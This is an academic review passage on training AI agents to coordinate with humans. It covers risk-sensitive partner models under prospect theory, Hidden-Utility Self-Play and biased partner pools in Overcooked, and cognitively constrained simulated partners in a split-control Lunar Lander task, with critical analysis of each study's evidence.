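In the stag hunt, optimism can help players cooperate. Suppose a hunter values points at face value but treats a probability p as if it were √p, so that a 64% chance feels like 80%. This hunter chooses stag once the probability that the partner will do the same exceeds 0.75², or about 56%. Two optimists can therefore cooperate when they are too unsure of each other for two expected-value players to do so.

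Planning ahead can help when the hunter's current action affects what the partner does later. Suppose a partner starts with hare and then copies whatever the hunter did in the previous round. A hunter who considers only the current round catches hare every time. Hunting stag throughout earns 3 points less than hunting hare in the first round and 1 point more in each later round, so it is the better choice for a hunter who looks at least five rounds ahead.

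Ferreira and colleagues suggest that people may be good at coordinating because they have such biases. Their model supports only the narrower claim that the biases would help players who had them. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3, the 1992 parameters raise the required certainty to 94%, so they do not produce this optimism.

### Learning how a partner treats risk

An agent that meets a stranger does not know which of these partners it has. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) propose a framework in which an agent reasons about a partner's unknown risk sensitivity and adapts to it. In psychology, "theory of mind" means attributing beliefs and intentions to others.

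A stag hunt with invented starting beliefs gives a simple version of the problem. An agent thinks its partner is equally likely to be one of two types. One type maximises expected points, and the other follows CPT with the 1992 parameters and a reference point of zero. Both types are 85% sure that the agent will hunt stag, and both choose noisily, with θ = 5. The expected-value type hunts stag 88% of the time, and the CPT type does so 11% of the time.

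1. Before the first round, the agent predicts a 50% chance that the partner will hunt stag. This is below 75%, so an agent that maximises expected points catches hare.
2. If the partner hunts stag in that round, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the expected-value type to 89%. If the partner catches hare, the probability of the CPT type rises to 88%.
3. The agent averages over the types to predict the next choice. After a stag, the chance of another is 79%, so the agent now hunts stag too. After a hare, the chance of a stag is only 20%, and the agent keeps catching hare.

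The calculation assumes that the partner's confidence in the agent stays at 85%, but a real partner might lose confidence after seeing the agent catch a hare.

Smith and Zhang tested their framework only with simulated partners. Their agent earned significantly higher team scores than one that assumed a rational partner, and its actions were more predictable and better suited to the partner's risk preferences. But a simulated partner has only the biases its designer gave it, so the result does not show that the agent could recognise a real person's attitude to risk.

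Smith and Zhang describe how they train such policies in a short companion paper in a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*. Ordinary Q-learning estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s by moving it towards the reward plus the value of what follows. Smith and Zhang list every possible next state with its probability and move the estimate towards the CPT value of that gamble:

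$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big(\rho_{\text{cpt}}(\tau)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

Here α is the learning rate, τ is the gamble over rewards and later values, and ρ_cpt converts that gamble into a CPT value. Unlike the main CPT-MADDPG algorithm as printed, this update changes which actions the policy prefers. A quantal level-k calculation then produces policies for both players. Smith and Zhang repeat the training over a range of CPT parameters, so they need no human data.

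The companion paper reports an experiment in which 38 people each played seven risky pursuit games with a robot partner. The robot used a policy trained for either risk-averse or risk-seeking partners, which did not always match the person. With the wrong policy, teams earned significantly less and completed fewer tasks. Games also took longer, and people rated the robot as less trustworthy. The robot tended to compensate in the wrong direction, so teams with a risk-averse person took more risks and teams with a risk-seeking person took fewer.

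This is evidence that a mistaken risk model harms real teams, but it is weaker evidence about CPT. Smith and Zhang induced caution by telling people that a large penalty was likely, and boldness by telling them that a small penalty was unlikely. Someone who believes that a large penalty is likely has good reason to avoid it, even if they don't distort any probabilities. The robot also kept a fixed policy in each condition, so the experiment did not test whether it could learn a person's attitude to risk during play.

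### Games without an equilibrium

Level-k methods don't need an equilibrium, because they stop after a set number of levels. This is useful under CPT, where a Nash equilibrium may not exist. The usual proof that every finite game has one relies on players being willing to randomize between equally good actions. Expected-value players are willing to, because any random mixture of those actions is just as good as either one.

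A CPT player may refuse to randomise between two actions it values equally. Suppose a hunter with a reference point of zero is 94.1% sure that the partner will hunt stag, which gives stag and hare the same CPT value of 2.63. If the hunter chooses by coin toss and evaluates the toss and the partner's behaviour as a single gamble, the gamble gives a 47% chance of 4 points, a 50% chance of 3 points and a 3% chance of nothing. Its CPT value is 2.52, lower than that of either action alone. This is because the hunter overweights the small chance of nothing, which hunting hare for certain would avoid.

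A CPT hunter always prefers one action or the other to a mixture. In the ordinary stag hunt, this removes only the equilibrium in which the hunters mix. But suppose the partner is a trickster who earns a point for joining when the hunter goes for hare, or for staying away when the hunter goes for stag. If the hunter always goes for stag, the trickster stays away, and the hunter would do better with hare. If the hunter always goes for hare, the trickster joins, and stag becomes better. With an expected-value hunter, the game has an equilibrium in which the hunter chooses each action half the time and the trickster joins 75% of the time. With a CPT hunter, it has no Nash equilibrium.

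*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) uses an alternative, equilibrium in beliefs, from Phillip Leclerc's 2014 thesis. Its probabilities describe each player's uncertainty about the other, so nobody has to choose at random. In the trickster game, the trickster thinks the hunter is equally likely to choose stag or hare, while the hunter is 94% sure that the trickster will turn up. Leclerc proved that such an equilibrium exists in any finite game if the players' reference points meet certain continuity conditions.

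### Simulated games between CPT and expected-value players

Waldner and colleagues simulated seven two-player games with three types of agent. An "AI" agent learns to maximise average reward. A "learning human" also learns from rewards but uses CPT to choose between actions. An "aware human" knows all the payoffs and responds to the other player's best reply. No people took part, and none of the agents learned from human data. Waldner and colleagues describe the work as an early analytical framework, not a predictive model of people.

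In the one-off stag hunt, each player scored 3 points if both hunted stag and 1 if both hunted hare. If they chose differently, the hare hunter scored 2 and the stag hunter nothing. Most pairings that included a simulated human settled on stag, but two AI agents paired together settled on hare. The learning human tracks what its opponent is likely to do, and the AI agent does not. This seems a more likely reason for the difference in cooperation than CPT, which changed the learning human's choice at most about 0.4% of the time in this game.

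The aware human shows that unrealistic reasoning about a partner can matter more than risk attitudes. In Chicken, each player wants the other to give way, and both lose 10 points if neither does. An aware human assumes that its opponent will respond to its move by giving way, although both players move at the same time. Two aware humans therefore crashed in every round. Loss aversion did not prevent the crashes, and expected-value players with the same assumption would also have crashed.

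Waldner and colleagues also tested a game that Vincent Crawford designed to have no Nash equilibrium for players who refuse to mix. All pairings settled on fixed actions, and they interpret this as confirming the theory. They suggest that learning noise may explain why two expected-value agents also failed to mix. But with the payoffs they print, the game has an ordinary equilibrium. The first player receives 2 points if both choose their first action, loses 1 if both choose their second, and otherwise gets nothing. The second player receives the negative of each payoff. The first player's first action is therefore always better, and the second player's best response is the second action. Standard theory predicts fixed actions with these payoffs, so the result does not demonstrate a failure caused by CPT.

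CPT had a clearer effect in a game studied by Jack Ochs, where it changed nearly half of the learning human's choices under two of the three ways of setting the reference point. No pairing reached the equilibrium in beliefs that Leclerc calculated. Across all the games, unusual behaviour did not consistently raise or lower rewards, so the simulations do not show that an expected-value AI has an advantage over a CPT player.

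### Evidence from people

*Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* offers some evidence that an agent can benefit from modelling how sure people need to be before they coordinate. The agent assumed that people coordinate when their confidence reaches a level matched to the risk, and it chose its best response. The researchers scored it against recorded human choices. It performed well at both low and high risk, whereas two simpler rules each did well at only one of these. One rule was to coordinate whenever the agent knew that conditions were right, and the other was to coordinate only if it knew that the person knew this too. At very high risk, the agent did worse than always playing safe. The people were not responding to the agent, so the study did not test live teamwork.

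Aref and colleagues studied people playing live against an AI, though as opponents rather than teammates. Eighty online workers each spent 40 rounds defending a six-node network against an attacker that learned by trial and error. The researchers treated the attacker as level 0 and the human defender as level 1. Half the participants saw forecasts based on the attacker's current policy, which is the information a level-1 player needs to choose a best response.

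The forecasts made no reliable difference. Participants who saw them protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the others. Participants may have ignored the forecasts or already made good predictions of their own. The study could also have missed a small benefit, and participants chose which version to join. Aref and colleagues state that they did not test whether people reason at level 1.

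The clearest pattern in participants' choices required no reasoning about the attacker. After a successful defence, participants chose the same node again 36% of the time with forecasts and 27% without. After a failure, they did so 13% of the time with forecasts and 8% without. Aref and colleagues consider this consistent with prospect theory but note that a simple habit of repeating what worked and changing what failed would produce the same pattern.

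To separate such explanations, researchers need to measure a person's expectations and risk attitude independently. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) uses a task that measures both. Players first forage alone under the threat of a predator, which shows how much risk they accept without a partner. They then forage in pairs, and each predicts the other's choice before making their own. The researchers ran 800 language-model agents on the task and compared them with a sample of 764 people. In a stag hunt, the same procedure could distinguish a hunter who chooses hare because they doubt their partner from one who trusts their partner but wants more certainty.

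## Training partners with hidden or biased rewards

The noisy builders and cautious hunters in earlier models still care about points, but a real partner may also care about things that earn no points, such as not having to handle onions. Designers can allow for this by training the agent to work with simulated partners whose rewards differ from the task's. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) call their version of this Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*.

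HSP builds on a two-stage method that uses no human data. The designer first trains a pool of partners by self-play, then trains an agent with partners drawn at random from the pool so that the agent learns to adapt to them. In fictitious co-play (FCP), for example, the pool consists of self-play agents saved at several stages of training. Their skill ranges from beginner to expert, but they have all learned from the game's own score.

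Yu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an Overcooked layout called Distant Tomato. Three-onion and three-tomato soups earn the same points, but the tomatoes are further away. Every partner in the FCP pool learned to cook only onion soup. An agent trained with this pool added onions when its partner was filling a pot with tomatoes, which made a mixed soup that earns no points.

### The hidden-utility game

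HSP gives the two players different rewards. The partner, with policy $\pi_w$, maximises a hidden reward $R_w$ that the other player does not know. A helper, with policy $\pi_a$, maximises the task reward $R_t$. Their policies solve the game if they form a Nash equilibrium:

$$J(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R_w)\ge J(\pi_a,\pi'_w\mid R_w),\qquad J(\pi_a,\pi_w\mid R_t)\ge J(\pi'_a,\pi_w\mid R_t)$$

Here J is the expected return under the reward written after the bar, and the inequalities hold for every alternative policy $\pi'_w$ or $\pi'_a$. Suppose the partner earns a hidden point for each tomato it puts in a pot and nothing for serving soup. It will keep filling pots with tomatoes, and the helper does best by serving the tomato soup.

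The helper goes along with its partner's preference for tomatoes because tomato soup earns task points, not because it shares that preference. If tomato soup were worthless, the helper would have no reason to go along. HSP therefore trains an agent to earn task points with people who want something other than points, rather than to help them get what they want.

### From random weights to a pool of partners

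There are far too many possible reward functions to search, so Yu and colleagues restrict the hidden reward to a weighted sum of events:

$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(s,a_1,a_2)$$

The feature $\phi_k$ records whether event k happens when the players take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ in state s, and $w_k$ is its weight. The events in Overcooked include picking up an onion, leaving a dish on the counter, putting a tomato in a pot and serving a soup. Yu and colleagues draw each weight at random from a fixed set of values. They then train a partner and a helper together under those weights and keep the partner.

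Different weights often produce almost the same behaviour, so the next step removes near-duplicates. For each partner, the method calculates the average number of times each event happens per game. It starts with a random partner and repeatedly adds the one whose event counts differ most from those already selected. If three partners place 30, 29 and 2 tomatoes per game and otherwise behave alike, a method that starts with the first will add the third before the second.

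Yu and colleagues trained 36 partners with random rewards and kept 18. They added 18 saved versions of agents trained on the game's own score with maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), a method related to FCP that rewards variety within the pool. The final agent then practised with partners drawn from the combined pool of 36. It can use its memory of the game so far to work out what its current partner is trying to do.

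In tests with human proxies, the agent scored lower in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit when Yu and colleagues kept all 36 random-reward partners instead of filtering them, which enlarged the pool to 54. It also did worse in Counter Circuit without the score-maximising MEP partners. The varied partners made learning less stable, so each update needed data from many games. Training broke down in three of the five layouts with only 50 or 100 games running in parallel, and Yu and colleagues used 300.

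### Results with programs and with people

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with FCP, MEP and a third pool method that rewards diverse play. The test partners were behaviour-cloned human proxies, scripted cooks with strong preferences, and 60 volunteers divided among the five layouts. Some of the average scores were:

| Test partner | Layout | Best of the other methods | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | Asymmetric Advantages | 291.7 | 300.3 |
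| Human proxy | Counter Circuit | 108.8 | 107.4 |
| Script that only places tomatoes | Distant Tomato | 23.3 | 277.9 |
| People who preferred onions | Distant Tomato | 343.7 | 340.3 |
| People | Many Orders | 323.5 | 382.5 |

The proxy scores are for one of the agent's two starting positions. In the other position in Asymmetric Advantages, HSP scored 217.1, against 203.8 for the best rival in the main comparison. But a version of MEP that practised more often with its weaker partners scored 218.8 there, so HSP's lead in that position depends on which version of MEP it is compared with.

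The large gain with the tomato script shows that HSP can handle a partner with a strong preference if the event features can describe that preference. Yu and colleagues made sure that no script matched a policy in the training pool, but "put a tomato in the pot" was one of the events whose weights they had varied. The script therefore behaves much like a partner with a high weight on that event.

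The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by helpfulness, and they clearly preferred HSP. When they then played for the highest score, HSP did about as well as the other methods in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring but significantly better in Counter Circuit, where it had shown no advantage with the proxies. Yu and colleagues found that the proxies' games covered only a small part of the range of human play, which may explain the difference.

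In Distant Tomato, the HSP agent correctly added tomatoes to partly filled tomato pots 1.41 times per game on average, while the other agents never did. It also spoiled such pots less often, 0.21 times per game compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the other agents. This is the best evidence that the hidden rewards prepared the agent for a preference that some people have.

The gains in the other layouts are harder to attribute to human bias. In Counter Circuit, the HSP agent passed more onions across the middle counter, and in Many Orders it collected 5.64 soups per game from a middle pot that agents trained with other methods mostly neglected. These strategies are efficient and would suit a partner without odd preferences too. Training with unusual partners may simply have exposed the agent to parts of the game that the other methods rarely explored.

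### What Lemma 5.1 proves

Yu and colleagues support the method with Lemma 5.1. For any fixed policy π, there is a hidden reward under which the game has a Nash equilibrium where the partner follows π.

With ordinary returns, this is trivially true, because if the hidden reward is zero everywhere, the partner earns nothing whatever it does and every policy is a best response. The proof uses a more demanding version in which players also earn a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of their choices. It takes the helper's best response to π as given, treats the helper as part of the environment, and works backwards from the partner's behaviour to a reward.

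Under this bonus, the partner's best policy is the Boltzmann formula applied to long-run values. It picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where Q(s, a) is the action's immediate hidden reward plus the value of what follows, and α is the weight of the bonus. Taking logarithms and subtracting the value of what follows gives the hidden reward:

$$R_w(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a^*\mid s)}+Q(s,a^*)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

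Here a* is the partner's most likely action in state s, and V(s′) is the value of the next state. The reward for a* can be chosen freely in each state, and the formula then determines the rewards of the other actions. An action the partner never takes would need an infinitely negative reward, so the construction can only approximate a policy that gives some actions zero probability.

The lemma assumes so little about people that it can fit either result of the tower choice, so it doesn't predict which tower most people will choose. The choice is a single decision, so there is no future value to subtract. In the experiment, 75% of builders chose the stable tower, which with α = 1 implies that its hidden reward is log 3, or 1.10, higher than the unstable tower's. If 75% had chosen the unstable tower, the same formula would have made that tower's reward 1.10 higher.

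The free choice of numbers also means that many different motives fit the same behaviour. Suppose a cook fetches a tomato 90% of the time and an onion 10% of the time. With α = 1 and no discounting, each of these hidden rewards gives exactly those proportions:

- Fetching an onion costs 2.2 points, and everything else is neutral.
- Holding a tomato is worth 2.2 points, and everything else is neutral.
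- Holding an onion is worth 10 points, but fetching one costs 12.2.

The third cook would be glad to be handed an onion. The lemma guarantees that suitable rewards exist, but it doesn't show which ones people have or how common each is.

The guarantee also does not apply to the rewards that HSP uses in practice. The proof allows a different reward for every state and action, while the algorithm uses weighted sums of a short list of events. In Coordination Ring, for example, none of the events depends on which direction a cook walks around the kitchen, so no choice of weights can represent a simple preference for walking clockwise, although a partner may still settle on one direction as a convention.

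### Partners who change during the game

The lemma covers only policies that depend on the current state alone. In Overcooked, the state includes the cooks' positions, the items, the orders and the time, but not what has happened between the players. Suppose the agent has ruined two of the cook's tomato soups in one game and served them promptly in another. If the two games later reach the same state, such a policy must behave the same way in both. A real cook might give up on tomatoes in the first game and carry on in the second.

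Yu and colleagues say that their result applies to consistent, non-adaptive people. A designer could add the game's history to the state, but the simulated partners in their pool have no memory and could not use it. The final agent adapts to its partners without ever practising with one who adapts to it. Yu and colleagues note that people told to get a high score may simply adapt to the agent, so in the part of their human study that used this instruction, they examined how the pairs played as well as what they scored.

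Sreedharan and co-authors address this gap in human-robot teaming by training agents in levels, as in level-k reasoning. An agent at one level practises with agents from the level below that adapt to its behaviour. Training the levels separately is meant to prevent the private conventions that often emerge when agents learn together.

### Starting from known biases

A designer can base training partners on biases that psychologists have documented, instead of drawing the partners' rewards at random. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Bias for Human-AI Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent as a best response to a pool of such partners in Overcooked. A project page about the work, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives as examples confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already believes), anchoring bias (staying too close to a first estimate) and loss aversion.

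These biases would affect different parts of a model of a cook. Loss aversion changes the reward, but serving soup in Overcooked brings only gains, so the designer has to decide what counts as a loss, such as an undelivered soup. Confirmation bias affects beliefs. A cook might see the agent fetch onions twice, decide that it always will, and then discount evidence to the contrary. A hidden reward that depends only on the current state cannot reproduce this behaviour, because the cook is reacting to the history of the game.

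Bansal and colleagues report that the biased pool improved performance over methods whose pools lacked such biases. Their abstract doesn't state the size of the improvement or the kind of test partner, so the result can't be counted as evidence from tests with people. The approach has an advantage over random weights because psychologists have observed these tendencies in people, though the designer still has to guess what form they take in a kitchen.

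### Changing the agent's own reward

Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024), in *BCR-DRL*, leave the partner alone and add terms to the reward of the agent that they are training:

$$r=\kappa_E r_E+\kappa_A r_A+\kappa_H r_H$$

The first term, $r_E$, contains the game's points and smaller rewards for steps towards a finished soup. The second is a bonus for actions that the agent rarely takes, equal to the negative logarithm of the action's probability. If the agent picks three actions with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, the bonuses are 0.36, 1.61 and 2.30. The average bonus over the agent's own choices is the entropy of its policy, so in effect the second term rewards the agent for acting less predictably.

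The third term, $r_H$, depends on the partner. It compares the agent's choice with the one it would make in an imagined situation where only the human had moved, and grows as the probabilities of the two choices diverge. The weights κ change during training. After 100 to 300 rounds, depending on the layout, both bonuses drop to zero and the agent learns from the game's reward alone.

The bonuses can therefore affect which strategies the agent discovers, but they contain no assumption about what people want. In Overcooked, information about what people want comes entirely from the behaviour-cloned partner the agent trains with. The bonuses will not make a clone cook tomatoes if it never does so already.

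All of Hao and colleagues' reported results are simulated. With human proxies it had not trained with, their agent scored about 20% more than its rivals in Cramped Room. In Asymmetric Advantages, it approached its final score after about 130 rounds instead of 210. The gain was small in Coordination Ring, where an ordinary agent already explores most of the kitchen. Hao and colleagues also mention preliminary trials in which the agent worked better with people than with simulated partners, but give no figures.

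### Partners trained with different hints

Partners can also behave differently because their designers gave them different extra rewards during training. An agent rarely serves a soup by accident, so designers often add small rewards for useful steps, which is called reward shaping. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, study partners that share the final goal but learned from different shaping rewards. They vary six reward weights between 0 and 10, for events such as picking up a dish and for being close to a pot.

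They choose ten sets of weights, train a population of agents on each, and take from each population the agent trained as a best response to the others. The ten resulting agents then vote on every move. The test partners are artificial agents trained with randomly chosen weights for the same six hints, and no people took part. The average scores were:

| Layout | Single baseline agent | HSP | Ten agents, same hints | Ten agents, varied hints (best version) |
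|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random3 | 20.6 | 26.8 | 67.4 | 131.4 |
| Random0_Medium | 15.0 | 14.8 | 36.2 | 59.3 |
| Unident_S | 22.5 | 24.9 | 35.8 | 78.5 |

The last two columns give the fairest test of varied hints, because both use ten voting agents. The best version scored 64% to 119% more than the other group. HSP, a single agent, did worse than either group of ten but about as well as the single-agent baseline, so much of its deficit may come from the lack of voting rather than from its hidden rewards.

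Powell and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the weights. Spreading them evenly over the whole range worked well. Using a small neural network to pick sets of weights with high predicted scores also worked well, even though these sets covered only 63% of the range on average. Purely random weights covered 92% of the range but usually gave the lowest scores of the four methods, so the quality of the partners evidently mattered as well as their variety.

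### The dispute over designer bias

Hand-picked rewards encode the designer's guesses about people. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that HSP needs someone who knows the task to choose suitable events. Their tomato example worked because they had noticed a preference people might have, built a layout where it mattered and included tomatoes in the list of events. In a less familiar task, the designer may not know which preferences to look for.

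An experiment with people suggests that these choices matter. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) uses a related method, behaviour shaping, which uses a set of behavioural rewards to simulate a varied population during training. Each participant compared the resulting agent with a self-play agent twice in each of five layouts. In all but one layout, people scored higher with the behaviour-shaping agent and preferred it. The researchers took the results in Forced Coordination as a sign that it is important to choose appropriate behavioural rewards.

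Defenders of broad pools can reply that the designer doesn't need to guess correctly. The pool only has to include partners who resemble real people, and an agent that can recognise its partner's style loses little by also practising with partners it will never meet. Yu and colleagues' Theorem 5.1 formalises this reply. It states that, for some distribution of hidden rewards, an agent trained on the resulting partners will do almost as well with people as one trained on people's actual policies.

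But the proof builds that distribution from the human policies. It rounds the policies' probabilities to a fine grid, assigns each rounded policy a reward, and sets that reward's probability to the share of people who follow the policy. With six actions, rewards of up to 20 points and a discount factor of 0.99, the grid would need steps of 1 in 4.8 million to guarantee a loss of no more than one point. The theorem shows that a suitable pool exists, but to build the pool this way, a designer would already need to know how people behave.

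Including people in the pool may also not be enough, because the agent learns to maximise its average score across all partners. It can practise with someone just like its human partner and still learn to disregard that person's preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent loses 10 points in every game by watching for a taste for tomatoes, but gains 250 with a partner who has that taste. If one partner in 36 has it, watching gains an average of 6.9 points per game, so the agent scores better by ignoring the possibility. If two do, the average gain is 13.9 points, so the agent scores better by watching.

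Some newer methods try to control the kind of variety in the pool. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) gives each team a bonus for actions that the current population of teams rarely takes. An action that the average team chooses 5% of the time earns a bonus of 3.0, while one it chooses 90% of the time earns 0.1. This bonus encourages differences between teams, unlike the similar formula from Hao and colleagues, so an individual player can remain predictable. A separate bonus for influencing one's partner favours actions that help the team coordinate. Designers can also create variety by limiting what simulated partners perceive or how quickly they act, though they must then guess those limits instead of the partners' tastes.

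Yu and colleagues suggest drawing hidden rewards from a distribution estimated from human data, mainly to reduce the computation needed to build a varied pool of partners. This would also help with the problem of proportions, because common preferences would appear more often in training. But the designer would then have to collect human data, which HSP was meant to avoid.

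## Limits on perception, timing and movement

Designers can also leave the simulated partner's reward unchanged and limit what the partner can see and do. A simulated cook might be rewarded with exactly the points the task offers, but notice a finished soup late or need a moment between button presses. Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, prefer such limits to biased rewards, partly because hand-picked rewards introduce designer bias. A partner with limits pursues the same goal as a person. Researchers can also measure reaction time directly, whereas they can only infer a preference for tomatoes from behaviour.

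### Behaviour as the best use of limited capacity

The idea behind this approach is that people do about as well as their limits allow. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn it into a method for building models of thinking. In simplified form, the strategy that a person should use is

$$h^*=\arg\max_{h\in H_B}\big(\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid h]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(h)]\big)$$

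Here $H_B$ is the set of strategies that the person's brain can carry out, and u is the value of the result. The cost term covers the time and mental effort that the strategy takes away from other decisions. Ortega and Braun's derivation of the Boltzmann formula also subtracts a penalty for deliberation from the reward, but it fixes how to calculate that penalty. Lieder and Griffiths leave the researcher to specify which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each one takes. The researcher then derives the best strategy, compares it with human data, and revises the assumed limits if the two disagree.

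Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution and learning have mostly solved this equation already and left people with simple rules to use instead of solving it in their heads. They say it is too early to know how closely people approach the optimum.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot has to judge which way a craft is drifting. Each glance takes 50 milliseconds and gives the right answer 60% of the time, and acting on a judgement takes another second. The pilot keeps looking until one answer leads the other by a set margin:

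| Lead required | Correct judgements | Correct judgements per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 glance | 60% | 34.3 |
| 2 glances | 69% | 34.8 |
| 3 glances | 77% | 32.9 |

A resource-rational pilot stops at a lead of two. Psychologists have compared when people stop with the best stopping point in similar experiments, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. According to Lieder and Griffiths, people gather too much evidence before deciding, like a pilot who waits for a lead of three. A robot that expected its partner to make the best use of limited time would therefore expect the partner to move sooner than they actually do.

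### What counts as a limit?

Bates, Sims and Jacobs (2020), in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, object that the method doesn't restrict what counts as a limit. The scarce resource is time in a theory of decisions, storage in a theory of memory, and the number of variables in a theory of reasoning. They warn that this freedom may lead to overfitting and "just-so" theorising, in which the researcher finds a limit to fit whatever people did.

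Such an explanation is easy to fit to the tower choice. Suppose a builder imagines one attempt at the unstable tower and compares the imagined score with the sure 20 points. The imagined tower stands 20% of the time, so the builder chooses the stable tower 80% of the time. This is close to the 75% in Kwon and colleagues' laboratory, and it requires no distortion of points or probabilities. But a builder who averages two imagined attempts chooses the stable tower 64% of the time, and one who averages five chooses it 33% of the time. A designer who sets the number of imagined attempts after seeing the data can therefore make the model favour either tower.

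Imagining one attempt is a poor strategy for this problem. It averages 20.2 points, less than a coin toss (20.5) and less than always building the unstable tower (21), which takes no thought. The designer would also have to argue that the strategy works well in most of the other decisions a person makes, which cannot be confirmed from the tower data.

Bates and colleagues propose expressing every limit as an information capacity. For memory, this means measuring how much of an original image someone could reconstruct from what they remember. Lieder and Griffiths reply that some limits differ in kind, such as limits on time and limits on working memory. They add that their method already requires researchers to base the assumed limits on evidence or to test them, though they agree that the field needs a more principled way to identify limits. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue that resource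 rationality helps researchers choose between models with the same limits but cannot settle fundamental disagreements about what the limits are.

The most convincing models therefore base their limits on measurements made outside the task. Simmons and colleagues set most of their delay and perception values from published studies of human reaction times and eyesight.

### A lander with two pilots

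Their task is a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a standard test for learning algorithms in which a small craft has to land between two flags. One player switches the main engine on and off and the other fires the left or right side thruster, so neither can land the craft alone. In many earlier systems for shared control, the AI could override or adjust the person's input, and people who distrusted an AI often took the whole task back. Splitting the controls prevents both. The players share a reward for approaching the pad slowly and upright, with a penalty for using fuel. A landing between the flags earns 100 points and a crash loses 100.

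The simulated partner's timing has four restrictions:

- Perception. The partner sees the craft as it was 80 to 110 milliseconds ago.
- Movement. A command takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the thruster.
- Recovery. After starting one input, the partner waits 120 to 150 milliseconds before it can start another.
- Duration. Each press lasts at least 80 milliseconds.

The first three ranges cover typical delays, which differ from partner to partner. Each time a partner starts an input, the program draws new delays from a distribution that occasionally produces a long one, as lapses of attention do in people. Releasing a key does not trigger a recovery period.

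A separate filter hides small changes in speed and tilt, based on Weber's law that the smallest change a person can notice is a constant fraction of the current value. Each partner's fraction is between 7% and 11% for speed and between 4.5% and 8% for tilt, and partners that are more sensitive to one are also more sensitive to the other. If a partner with a 9% fraction last registered a speed of 0.5, it keeps perceiving 0.5 until the true speed has changed by 0.045, even if that change builds up slowly.

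Taken literally, Weber's law would give the partner unlimited sensitivity near zero, just when it needs to land. Simmons and colleagues therefore set a minimum noticeable change in speed. For tilt, the threshold in radians is

$$w_\theta\,(|\theta|+1)$$

where θ is the tilt that the partner last registered and $w_\theta$ is its Weber fraction. They halve this within 10 degrees of vertical or horizontal and quarter it within 2 degrees, because people judge angles more finely there. With a fraction of 6%, a partner that believes the craft is upright notices a tilt of about 0.9 degrees. If it believes that the craft is leaning by 17 degrees, it notices only a change of about 4.5 degrees.

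Each partner first learns, under its own limits, to fly alone using both the main engine and the side thrusters. Simmons and colleagues then freeze 45 of these partners and give them the side thrusters. The AI agent learns to run the main engine with a partner drawn at random for each game. The agent can see which side thruster its partner is firing, but the partner sees only the craft's movement, not the agent's engine.

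The AI agent itself has none of these delays. By contrast, *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) capped its AI agents' input rate at that of an average player in an experiment with 119 participants. All the agents in the comparison had this limit, so the experiment does not show whether the cap made them better teammates.

### How closely the partners resembled people

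In a small pilot, 20 people from the researchers' department and their colleagues each flew ten games alone. None had played before. The 45 constrained partners and 45 agents without limits flew the same ten starts. Simmons and colleagues described each pilot by 22 features, such as the length of key presses and the speed at the end of the game, and measured the energy distance between groups:

$$\mathcal{E}(X,Y)=2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

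Here X and X′ are two pilots drawn at random from one group, and Y and Y′ are two drawn from the other. The first term measures how far apart the groups are, and the other two subtract the variety within each group. Two groups with identical distributions have a distance of zero.

The constrained agents were at a distance of 4.12 from the human players, and the unconstrained agents were at 7.41. Two random halves of the human sample were 1.19 apart on average, with a 95% range of 0.57 to 3.03. The limits removed about half of the agents' distance above that 1.19 average, but the constrained agents still fell outside the range expected of real players. Because the human sample was so small, the ranking of the two kinds of agent is more reliable than the exact distances.

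The constrained agents were closer to people on 15 of the 22 features. These averages show where the limits helped and where they did not:

| Feature | People | Constrained | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side-thruster press | 299 ms | 280 ms | 47 ms |
| Length of a main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time with neither control active | 45% | 31% | 45% |
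| Preference for one direction | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Score | 77 | 109 | 286 |

The match on side-thruster presses is impressive because both averages are far above the 80-millisecond minimum that the designers imposed. Some of the other matches may reflect only a similar level of skill. Final speed, distance from the pad and score all measure how well someone flies, so any mediocre pilot would look more like these beginners than an expert would. A comparison with half-trained agents that had no delays could have shown whether low skill alone explains these matches.

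The constrained agents corrected a tilt faster than they could see a change and respond to it, which took them at least 140 milliseconds. They must often have been firing the right thruster before the tilt reached the angle at which the researchers started timing. They may have anticipated the tilt from the craft's speed of rotation, which the filter does not cover. Simmons and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could use this speed to work out the hidden angle. People took more than twice as long as the agents, perhaps because they also needed time to decide.

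The agents were also too similar. Their scores had a standard deviation of 50 points, compared with 211 for the participants, who tended either to land consistently or to crash nearly every time. An AI agent trained with this pool may therefore get too little practice with the weakest beginners.

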